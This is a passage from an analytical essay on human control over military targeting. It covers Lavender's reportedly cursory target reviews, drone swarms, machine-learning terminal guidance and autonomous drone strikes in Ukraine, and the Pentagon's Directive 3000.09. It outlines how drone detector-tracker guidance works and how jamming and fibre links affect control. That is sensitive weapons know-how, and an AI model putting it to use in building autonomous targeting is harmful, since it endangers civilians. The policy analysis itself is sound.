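The commanders' comments are more revealing than the percentage. One felt overloaded when they could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to pick each one by hand. At other times, the radio network fell so far behind that the display was at least half a minute out of date, and the commander kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander recalled. This was harmless with Bluetooth signals, but a commander using live weapons would have been sending them to places that civilians might have entered since the last update.

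Several people helped run the swarm. A team leader suggested tactics, safety spotters watched the launch area, and others changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of the programme, lists five human roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator who controlled the swarm, and an engineer responsible for its health.

The Tomahawk and OFFSET results are compatible because the tasks differed. Tomahawk operators made decisions about individual missiles, and their performance fell at 16 missiles. The swarm commanders gave orders to groups, and struggled when they had to deal with vehicles one by one. A commander who divided a two-hour shift equally among 100 vehicles would have 72 seconds for each, including time spent talking to the team. A person who can direct a hundred robots in groups therefore can't carefully judge a hundred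 attacks that come close together.

### Twenty seconds per name

Even without a swarm, software can let one person approve more attacks by proposing targets. In April 2024 the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation of software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets, according to Common Dreams. The Conversation describes two related systems from +972's reporting. Habsora, also called the Gospel, picks out buildings, and Where's Daddy? alerts the army when someone on Lavender's list goes home, often to their family.

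According to a passage reprinted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt the software's list of targets early in the war without having to examine its reasons or the raw intelligence behind them. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. It occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

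The Israeli army rejects this account of the human role, saying that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*, the army did not deny that Lavender exists. Abraham's sources are anonymous and the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate, so the figure may not apply to every unit or the whole war. But the army's answer does not really contradict it, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision.

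The reported check, confirming that each target is male, could catch very few mistakes. Suppose that 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that 95 of those 100 people are men (the 95 is an invented figure). The check would remove five wrong names and leave 95. To find those, someone would have to look at why the software chose them. Nover, citing the Guardian, reports 37,000 potential targets. If the 10 per cent error rate held across that list, it would include 3,700 mistakes, though this is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake.

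The time needed for proper reviews is easy to work out. For N targets and t seconds on each, the reviewer hours are

H = N × t / 3,600

| Targets | Time on each | Reviewer hours | Reviewers needed to finish in one eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 37,000 | 20 seconds | 206 | 26 |
| 37,000 | 10 minutes | 6,167 | 771 |

Spending ten minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds takes 30 times as much work, but a hundred reviewers could still get through all 37,000 names in about eight working days. When a ship is under attack, the missile's speed limits how long an officer can think, whereas the time available to review each name on a list depends mostly on how many reviewers the army assigns and how many targets it wants each day.

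An army might reply that few people have the right language and intelligence skills, and that a target may stay in one place for only a few minutes. Someone does have to check where the person is and who else is there just before the strike, but reviewers can examine whether the person is a militant days earlier. Having ten minutes doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In the Tomahawk test, the wrong recommendation led students to make more mistakes even though they had the contradictory information in front of them.

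### Maven and the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is American software for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. Bondar and Mande write that soldiers do use it, and that it gives its users a shared picture of intelligence but does not plan missions or coordinate thousands of drones.

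The United States used AI decision-support systems in its 2026 war against Iran, according to Resnick Samotin. This does not show that the software selected the targets or set the pace of the strikes. Even a very high number of strikes per day would not prove that people rushed their checks, because planners can spend years studying air bases and missile factories, then hit hundreds of them in the first days of a war. A thousand strikes in a day could follow ten-minute reviews by 21 people working about eight hours each, or 20-second reviews by one person working less than six hours. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what they looked at and how often they rejected a target.

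### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon overlooks autonomy in software that directs weapons. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so the term could cover more than the drones and missiles people usually have in mind. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike could meet the definition by directing other weapons. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any "agent" with that ability, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. President Trump's administration ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, which they see as a chance to make the change.

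They want the United States to build such software faster and start experimenting with it now, under rules that also require someone to test it and take responsibility for it.

Their argument is strongest when the work is split between machines. A drone might only fly to coordinates and explode there, while a separate program picks out vehicles in satellite images and sends the drone their coordinates without human approval. An official who examined each part separately might decide that neither was an autonomous weapon, because the drone selects no targets and the program carries no explosive. Together they are an autonomous weapon, so a sensible definition has to cover the whole chain.

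But Bondar and Mande go further, writing that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that could include a program that sorts photographs for an analyst, or even one that schedules ammunition deliveries. It would also include Lavender, which their formal definition leaves out if an officer approves each target.

Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a system is not autonomous in itself if it detects targets and shows them to an operator who decides whether to attack. There is a good case for distinguishing such systems from weapons that choose their own targets, because the distinction keeps responsibility with an identifiable person. If an army classed the software as such a weapon, an officer who approved a bad target could more easily blame the machine.

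Engineers testing a weapon that attacks on its own mainly need to know what it will hit, but when they test software that advises people, they also need to know whether automation bias leads those people to accept its mistakes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that this bias erodes a user's ability to control an AI system, even with a person in the loop.

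Under this distinction, software counts as giving "advice" if a person has to approve its output, even if the approval is a formality. This includes software whose output an officer always approves after 20 seconds per name, although the results would be nearly the same without the officer. Bondar and Mande's narrower definition does not solve this problem, and their broader one solves it only by covering almost everything.

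A better approach would be to keep the distinction but make armies show that the approval step works. They could add targets they know are wrong to the list before reviewers see it, then count how many the reviewers reject. Before any strike, a second team would have to remove the planted targets that the reviewers approved. If 100 out of 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, 20 wrong targets get through. If they catch 5 per cent, 95 get through, and the army should have to test and approve the software as if it attacked by itself. The test would not catch everything, because an army can plant only the kinds of mistake it has already thought of.

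## Machine-learning guidance on drones in the war in Ukraine

A person who rejects a bad target can stop the attack only if the order reaches the weapon. In Ukraine, such orders often don't get through, because both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Reuters found that by November 2025 jamming was everywhere along the front.

The typical weapon in the war is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive and a camera. The pilot watches its video and steers it into the target. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise on the same frequency. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer beside the target works best just before impact. If the drone is 10 km from the pilot and 500 m from the jammer, the jammer is 20 times closer, and each watt it transmits arrives 400 times as strong. A drone flying at 20 m/s would then stop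 receiving the pilot's commands 25 seconds before impact, and would be wasted unless it could finish the attack alone.

Terminal guidance covers this gap by steering the drone from when it locks onto a target until impact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that a 20 km strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without it. Drones that fly further also lose satellite navigation to jamming. To replace it, software matches the roads, rivers and shape of the land seen by the drone's camera to stored satellite images, according to Ukraine's defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

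Machine-learning guidance was rare on drones at first. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Trench Art dates large-scale use of the guidance to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

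### From camera image to impact

The details differ between makers, but a full version of the software works in five steps:

1. The camera supplies a stream of images, perhaps 30 a second.
2. A detector, which is a neural network, draws a box around each object that resembles its training examples. It gives the box a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.83", and discards boxes that score below a set threshold.
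3. The pilot or the software chooses one box. This is the lock.
4. A tracker searches each new image for the same patch of pixels and moves the box to it.
5. The steering software measures how far the box is from the centre of the image and turns the drone to close the gap.

Distance makes this harder. The table assumes a camera that covers 60 degrees with 1,280 pixels, a truck 6 m long and a drone flying at 20 m/s.

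| Distance at lock | Width of the truck in the image | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 24 pixels | 15 s |
| 1 km | 7 pixels | 50 s |
| 2 km | 4 pixels | 100 s |

CSIS reports that the range of Ukrainian recognition modules, small computers that makers can fit to many kinds of drone, has increased from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. Their cameras may be better than the one in the table, but at the longer distances a pilot may still see very little. In a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко and a colleague, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian soldier praises the software because you may not even see the target, while the AI spots it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. A pilot who approves that target has little more information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had.

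The third step determines whether the drone is a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon. It is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the box, because the drone then attacks a target that a person selected, even if the radio fails a second later. If the software chooses the box, no person has selected the target and the weapon is autonomous. The camera, computer and tracker can be identical in both cases.

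Some drones do not need the detector. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a simple homing system on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks onto a target, and the software follows a moving patch that stands out from its background, without classifying it. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. As far as is known, machine vision in most of these attacks only followed a target that an operator had picked.

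A tracker can also lead a weapon away from the target its operator chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a more expensive Russian loitering munition, locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

### What the hit rates rest on

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation, including the last approach to the target, raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Crews could then hit a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The success rates and drone counts are roughly consistent, since a 10–20 per cent success rate works out to an average of five to ten drones per hit, and a 70–80 per cent rate to fewer than two.

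The evidence behind the figures is thin. CSIS drew on interviews with military officials and drone makers, who have an interest in good results. A hit meant landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point on the target. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, for a module costing about $70 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, but that figure rests on preliminary data from one brigade.

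The hit rate without machine-learning guidance is also uncertain. An unnamed Ukrainian official cited in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* said in 2024 that hit rates for manually flown drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent. Guidance that raises the rate to 80 per cent cuts the number of drones needed per hit by about 40 per cent if the rate was 50 per cent before, and by almost 90 per cent if it was 10 per cent.

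It also matters which flights people count. Let A be the chance that a drone gets close enough to lock on, and B the chance that it then hits. The overall hit rate is

H = A × B

Terminal guidance mainly improves B, the share of drones that hit after getting close to their targets. If 90 per cent of drones get close enough, raising B from 20 to 85 per cent raises the overall hit rate, H, from 18 to about 77 per cent, much as CSIS reports. But if gunfire, faults or earlier jamming stop half of the drones on the way, even a perfect tracker can't raise H above 50 per cent. A reported hit rate of 80 per cent therefore means either that at least 80 per cent of all launched drones got within range or that the count left out early losses.

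A fair test would assign guided and unguided drones at random to similar missions and count every launch. Even without such a test, the benefit is probably real and large, because trackers solve the problem of jamming near the target, and both armies have fitted them to cheap drones in large numbers. But its size is much less certain than the repeated claim of a "fourfold" improvement suggests.

### Drones that have selected their own targets

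Russia's V2U is the most frequently discussed drone of this kind. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg over 40–60 km and navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. Its computer, a small Jetson Orin module from the American chip company Nvidia, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available object detector.

United24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI powered V2U strike drone* notes that a person could take over early V2Us through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem, according to CSIS, so nobody could have approved or stopped their attacks after launch.

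CSIS infers that V2Us pick targets from their software and how they behave in flight. A missing modem doesn't prove this, because a drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't need one either. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* is more cautious, because it was unclear what the developers had trained the drone to attack.

V2Us also fly in groups of six or seven. CSIS infers that they may recognise one another by markings on their wings. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a decision by the group, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been able to direct the attack. Observers on the ground could hardly have told whether an operator was doing so.

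The best-documented case occurred on 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

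Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the evidence that no pilot was involved. The drone flew in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals. The Nvidia computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack. The code is the most important evidence because it distinguishes a drone that searches for targets from one that flies to coordinates, but only Ukrainian investigators have described it. Nvidia confirmed the identity of the modules from photographs, but the modules in the photographs came from two other drones.

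Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia caused without a human in the loop. People still made the worst decision in the attack, which was to send a weapon to a petrol station in a city. The software chose only among objects at that station, much as a Brimstone missile in indirect mode chooses a target within a box its crew has drawn. Because the drone crashed on the way, the deaths are not evidence that it mistook people for propane tanks.

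The Ukrainian developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about another use of such weapons, according to Сизов's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026). He said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut, drones entered a chosen area, lost contact with their operators, searched for targets and attacked. Ukrainians later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. If the account is right, autonomous drones killed people well before the attack in Zaporizhzhia. But it comes from the supplier of the technology, and finding bodies afterwards does not establish which weapon killed them. Kokhanovskyi called it a test and said the system was not in wide use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026).

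*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) describes a more recent trial, which Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed to Kramer just after losing his post as Ukraine's defence minister. Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those strikes.

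Ukraine's newest interceptor drones, which destroy the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against cities, automate 95 per cent of the process, according to Online.UA's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already capable of autonomously shooting down Russian fighters*. The operator still selects the target and orders the attack. The Bumblebee, an attack drone made by a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). That description does not establish whether a person confirms the target first. A Ukrainian officer whom TechSpot quoted in 2025 warned that a version of the Shahed called the MS001 identifies and ranks targets by itself. The drone also carries a radio modem, so an operator could have taken part in its attacks.

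Bondar and Mande wrote for CSIS in July 2026 that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where "edge" means on the drone itself. By their definition, such a drone receives only a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. But they also write, later in the paper, that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The later V2U drones probably met the usual, less demanding definition of an autonomous weapon before the paper came out, and the findings from Zaporizhzhia strengthen the case.

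It is less clear how widely Russia uses such drones. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reports that three days before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian expert known as Flash said Russia had begun to use autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers. Kramer, writing in August, calls the system experimental, and Ukrainian officials describe a series of tests that began in May. Both descriptions could be accurate if Russia is testing the drones by launching many of them at a city.

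### How learned recognition fails

A detector is least reliable on scenes unlike its training pictures. Snow, smoke, mud or a different season can change a vehicle's appearance more than a difference in vehicle model would. A drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that Russia had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone in virtual reality. Simulated images are cheap to produce and already labelled, but they leave out much of the clutter of a real street.

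CSIS credits Ukrainian software with countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists camouflage, bad weather and fast movement among the problems that have slowed wider use. Both can be true because a network that has learned to recognize one kind of dummy tank can still attack a new kind. Developers need a constant supply of new pictures to keep up as the enemy changes its decoys. The Institute for the Study of War found footage of the Lancet hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but no footage of it attacking camouflaged targets.

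More training data would reduce only some of these errors. Soldiers on both sides drive ordinary pickups and vans. If an army pickup and a farmer's pickup look the same from above, no detector can distinguish them by appearance. A person might notice that one has stopped at a school, or know from other intelligence who is driving.

The Ukrainian figures measure hits, not mistaken targets, so any estimate of wrong attacks has to use invented error rates. Suppose that a detector recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. Near the trenches it might scan ten military trucks and five civilian ones. On average it would flag 9.5 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1 per cent of the trucks it flagged would be civilian. On a road 60 km behind the front, with ten military trucks and 200 civilian ones, the same software would flag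 9.5 military trucks and four civilian ones, so about 30 per cent would be civilian. A module's good record at the front therefore doesn't show that it would make few mistakes on the longer-range drones that attack supply roads.

Developers can raise the score that a box needs before the software accepts it. This reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real targets, and an army under pressure may prefer to accept more false alarms. In an interview with Fleming (2025), *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law, asked whether such systems might produce too many false alarms and said that nobody really knew yet because the technology was immature.

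Recognizing surrender is even harder. The CSIS report on Ukraine opens by quoting a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until surrendering. A pilot watching through a camera can see raised hands and turn the drone away. A detector's label of "person" or "soldier" doesn't show whether someone is fighting, giving up or too badly wounded to move. A wounded soldier lying still can look much like one taking cover.

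Terminal guidance has a milder form of this problem even when a person picked the target. If the link fails just after the drone locks on at 1 km, nobody can call off the attack for the next 50 seconds, which is far longer than a soldier needs to drop a weapon. Locking on from further away protects the attack better against jamming but lengthens the time in which nobody can stop it. The duty to cancel an attack when the facts change is therefore a reason to lock on late, or at least to use software that lets the pilot break off for as long as the radio still works. The timing hardly matters if the target is a parked tank, but it can determine whether a soldier who surrenders is spared.

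### Keeping the pilot with a fibre-optic cable

A drone can also avoid jamming by using a fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The thin glass cable unrolls behind the drone and carries video and commands, so the pilot can see the target and change the drone's course until impact.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that Russia and Ukraine had trouble bringing machine-learning drones to the front in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. For a while, then, their response to jamming gave people more control over the last seconds of an attack.

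The cable adds weight and limits range. Standard coated optical fibre weighs roughly 67 g per kilometre, so 20 km weighs about 1.3 kg without the spool. A drone that can lift 3 kg would use nearly half its capacity to carry that much fibre. Reaching 80 km, the range of a Molniya-2, would take 5.4 kg of fibre, more than many small drones can carry. CSIS gives this as a reason for the Molniya's design, since homing software weighs almost nothing and doesn't reduce the drone's range or explosive load.

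The cable must also cover the whole path the drone flies, not just the distance to the target. Circling over a road for ten minutes at 15 m/s uses another 9 km of cable. Fibre therefore suits a direct flight to a known position better than a long wait for a target to appear. The cable can also snag or break on the way.

Fibre doesn't reduce the crew either. Each drone still needs its own pilot and support team, and they have to work near the front, where pilots have become prime targets. An army short of soldiers has good reason to want a drone that a crew can launch and leave. Some pilots can work much farther away. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* (2026), Fedorov reports that pilots have shot down aerial targets from hundreds and thousands of kilometres away. Remote piloting works where the drone has a good connection,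 as it may over a defended city, but much less well above enemy trenches full of jammers.

### Does an unrestrained enemy force the other side to follow?

Supporters of autonomy often argue that a country cannot hold back while its enemy goes ahead. Bondar and Mande write that Russia learns from every engagement by its autonomous drones, and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating. Fedorov went further in a New York Times interview quoted by razomua.media. He called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and predicted that countries that have them will be protected.

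The war supports the weaker claim that jamming pushed both sides towards terminal guidance, because a side that relied on unprotected radio links lost many of its drones without achieving anything. The pressure came from the enemy's jammers, not its autonomous weapons, and both sides could respond to it while people still chose the targets.

The order of events also fits badly with the idea that Ukraine followed Russia. If Kokhanovskyi is right about the date, Ukraine tried out drones that select their own targets before the V2U became known. After more than a year of V2U attacks, it still had not mass-produced a counterpart. Ukraine may have held back mostly because the drones did not work well enough, rather than out of restraint, since CSIS found that the technology was not ready and Fedorov was eager to go ahead. Still, Ukraine kept fighting effectively during that time, which is hard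 to reconcile with the view that it had no choice.

Ukraine also can't defend against a V2U by copying it, because a Ukrainian drone that hunts for trucks does nothing to stop one. Jamming can't stop a V2U once it has no link to break, so Ukraine needs guns, nets and interceptors. An interceptor's operator can still choose the target, as Ukrainian operators do now. If Russia sent more drones at once than operators could handle, there would be a strong case for automatic interception, for the same reasons as on a warship. Those interceptors would, however, be targeting machines rather than people.

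The pressure to use machine-learning guidance is greatest where an army wants to hit moving vehicles far behind a jammed front. Fibre is too heavy at that distance, radio is unreliable, and stored coordinates are useless once a truck has driven off. Satellite links can help, and Russia reportedly uses Starlink on its reconnaissance Molniyas, but they add to the cost and depend on a foreign company. Fedorov expects the next push at this range. According to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI*, he said that Russia would eventually find an answer to Ukraine's current medium-range strikes, and that Ukraine would then need something new, such as cheap drones that find their own targets. Civilian traffic on roads this far behind the front also makes mistakes more likely.

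*Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Ukraine officially keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions. Soldiers quoted in October in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) also say that people decide whether to attack. The tests near Bakhmut and in Crimea do not fit that principle, unless choosing the search area counts as the human decision. Russia has accepted in the Geneva talks that people should control weapons, but wants each state to decide how. A Russian officer could then claim to control a V2U by programming it before launch.

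Ukraine's principle may not last. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace humans. When CSIS examined the matter, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so the government could relax its practice without changing any law.

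## United States limits: the Pentagon's directive and Anthropic's contract terms

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, but the Pentagon wrote it for itself, can rewrite it, and relies on its own officials to restrain the department. President Trump ordered a revision in 2026. The same year, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, an American AI company that refused to let the armed forces use its software in fully autonomous weapons. That refusal depends on a supplier being able to restrain its customer.

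### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive is not a ban, though news reports sometimes describe it as one. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The armed forces may build any lawful autonomous weapon that passes the required tests and is approved.

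The Department of Defense requires weapon designs to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately vague standard. According to an American white paper from 2018, the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. A crew might choose the target, for example, but let the missile steer itself. The rules for screens and controls are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to see which actions the system will take by itself, what state it is in, and how to switch functions on and off. A control station that followed these rules would have shown the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it.

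Testers must use realistic conditions, including opponents who adapt and try countermeasures, and must look for unexpected behaviour in the software. But the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and assigns the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on thresholds.

The threshold matters because rarer mistakes take many more trials to rule out. If a weapon wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle with probability p in each encounter, the chance that n independent encounters pass without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 per cent, testers need 299 encounters without a wrong attack. For 0.1 per cent, they need 2,995. Testers can simulate thousands of encounters cheaply, and the directive encourages simulation, but the results are only reliable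 if the simulated road is close enough to a real one.

### Six approvals or one waiver

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At both stages, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also require test results, a full legal review, adequate operator training and a plan for monitoring the weapon in service.

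Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning sudden or massed ones;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects to defend deployed drones and robot ships;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

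Exempt weapons still have to meet the rules on testing and human judgment. The exemption for defending uncrewed ships is oddly broad because it does not require a sudden or massed attack. It therefore covers a gun on an uncrewed ship in more situations than the same gun on a destroyer, even though holding fire would put no crew at risk.

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. A weapon that would normally need six approvals can then go ahead with one. As written, the waiver doesn't cover the testing rules or the human judgment standard, though the department might apply both loosely when rushed. A recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

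### Three weapons and a flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding which weapons need the senior review. The table applies the directive's rules to Phalanx, to a radar-seeking munition like the Harpy, and to an imaginary drone that patrols a road behind enemy lines, uses a trained neural network to look for army trucks, and has no radio link. The last row covers the same drone with a radio link and a person who approves every attack.

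| Weapon | Who selects the target | Can an operator stop it? | Purpose | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | The weapon | Yes | Defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Radar-seeking munition | The weapon | No | Attacks air defences | Yes, twice |
| Hunter drone without a link | The weapon | No | Attacks trucks | Yes, twice |
| Hunter drone with approval only | A person | Yes | Attacks trucks | No |

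Phalanx fits the exemption easily when missiles are seconds away. A single slow drone nine minutes from the ship probably doesn't count as a time-critical or saturation attack. If it doesn't, commanders would need senior approval to leave the gun in automatic against that drone, because the directive requires such approval for using an exempt weapon outside its exempt purposes.

The Harpy needs both reviews because it attacks radars that nobody has selected. A conventional anti-radar missile could have a nearly identical seeker and may not need the reviews. The directive treats the missile as semi-autonomous if its crew has picked out one radar and fires so that the seeker will probably find only that one.

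Reviewers would have the most trouble with the hunter drone. In the earlier example of a supply road, about 30 per cent of the trucks the software flagged were civilian. Reviewers would have good reason to reject a drone with that record, but the directive sets no numerical limit that would oblige them to. If they approved it, engineers could keep retraining the network. Each new version would need testing, but it would need a new senior review only if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Moving the drone from the trenches to a supply road ought to count as a substantial difference, but adding pictures of snow-covered trucks to the training data probably wouldn't, even if they changed the drone's behaviour in unexpected ways.

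A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack skips the directive's review as long as it has no mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously. That wording is awkward for drones like the Altius, which can reportedly attack alone but in practice wait for an operator's approval. The Pentagon could treat such a drone as semi-autonomous if nobody planned to use its autonomous mode. Turning that mode on later would need senior approval, though the change itself might take only a software update.

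### What outsiders know about the reviews

The Congressional Research Service's primer does not name any weapon that has passed or failed the senior review. Pentagon officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, though they have argued that it may have to if its competitors do. Just Security found no reports that American forces have fielded offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no official denial. It mentions projects that could eventually lead to such weapons, such as Whiplash, which aims to build armed autonomous jet skis.

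An expert quoted by Breaking Defense said that before 2023 it was unclear how to start a review. The 2023 revision set out the steps and created a working group to advise on them. Congress now receives a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons, a requirement that lasts until the end of 2029. The public cannot tell without seeing these reports whether officials have approved or rejected any weapons, or held any reviews at all.

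There is better evidence on the Pentagon's wider rules for responsible AI, which the directive applies to weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the finished system. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

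These figures don't show that anyone broke the directive, because the ten projects are a small part of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But senior reviewers can approve an autonomous weapon for fielding only if a monitoring scheme exists, and they depend on project staff to set one up. The three reviewers may catch few problems if the offices below them have almost no staff.

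### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11, gave the defence secretary 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required yearly reviews after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon could have revised the directive privately, but the law would require it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days.

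NSPM-11 says little about what should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, controllable and "respect the chain of command". It also says that America's competitors use AI with little regard for human oversight. It does not mention the human judgment standard or the senior review, so Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could keep both, tighten them or drop them. Hegseth seems impatient with such steps. In a January speech quoted by NPR, he said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

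Some Democrats in Congress fear the update will weaken human control, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the directive maintains this. The official is wrong about the directive, which has a procedure for approving weapons with nobody in the loop. If the Pentagon wants to require a human in the loop for every critical decision, it would have to write that into the update.

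Horowitz, now out of government, is less worried and trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That is reasonable when failures hurt the people who choose the weapons, as when a missile misses or hits a friendly ship. That insistence protects civilians on an enemy road less, because a drone that destroys many army trucks and some farmers' trucks may still look like a good weapon to its users.

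### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), at the same level as the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East. It is meant to get industry to build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers and all the services to use them.

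The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach a first working stage by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Setting up a new combatant command requires legislation, but under the memo the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does nothing.

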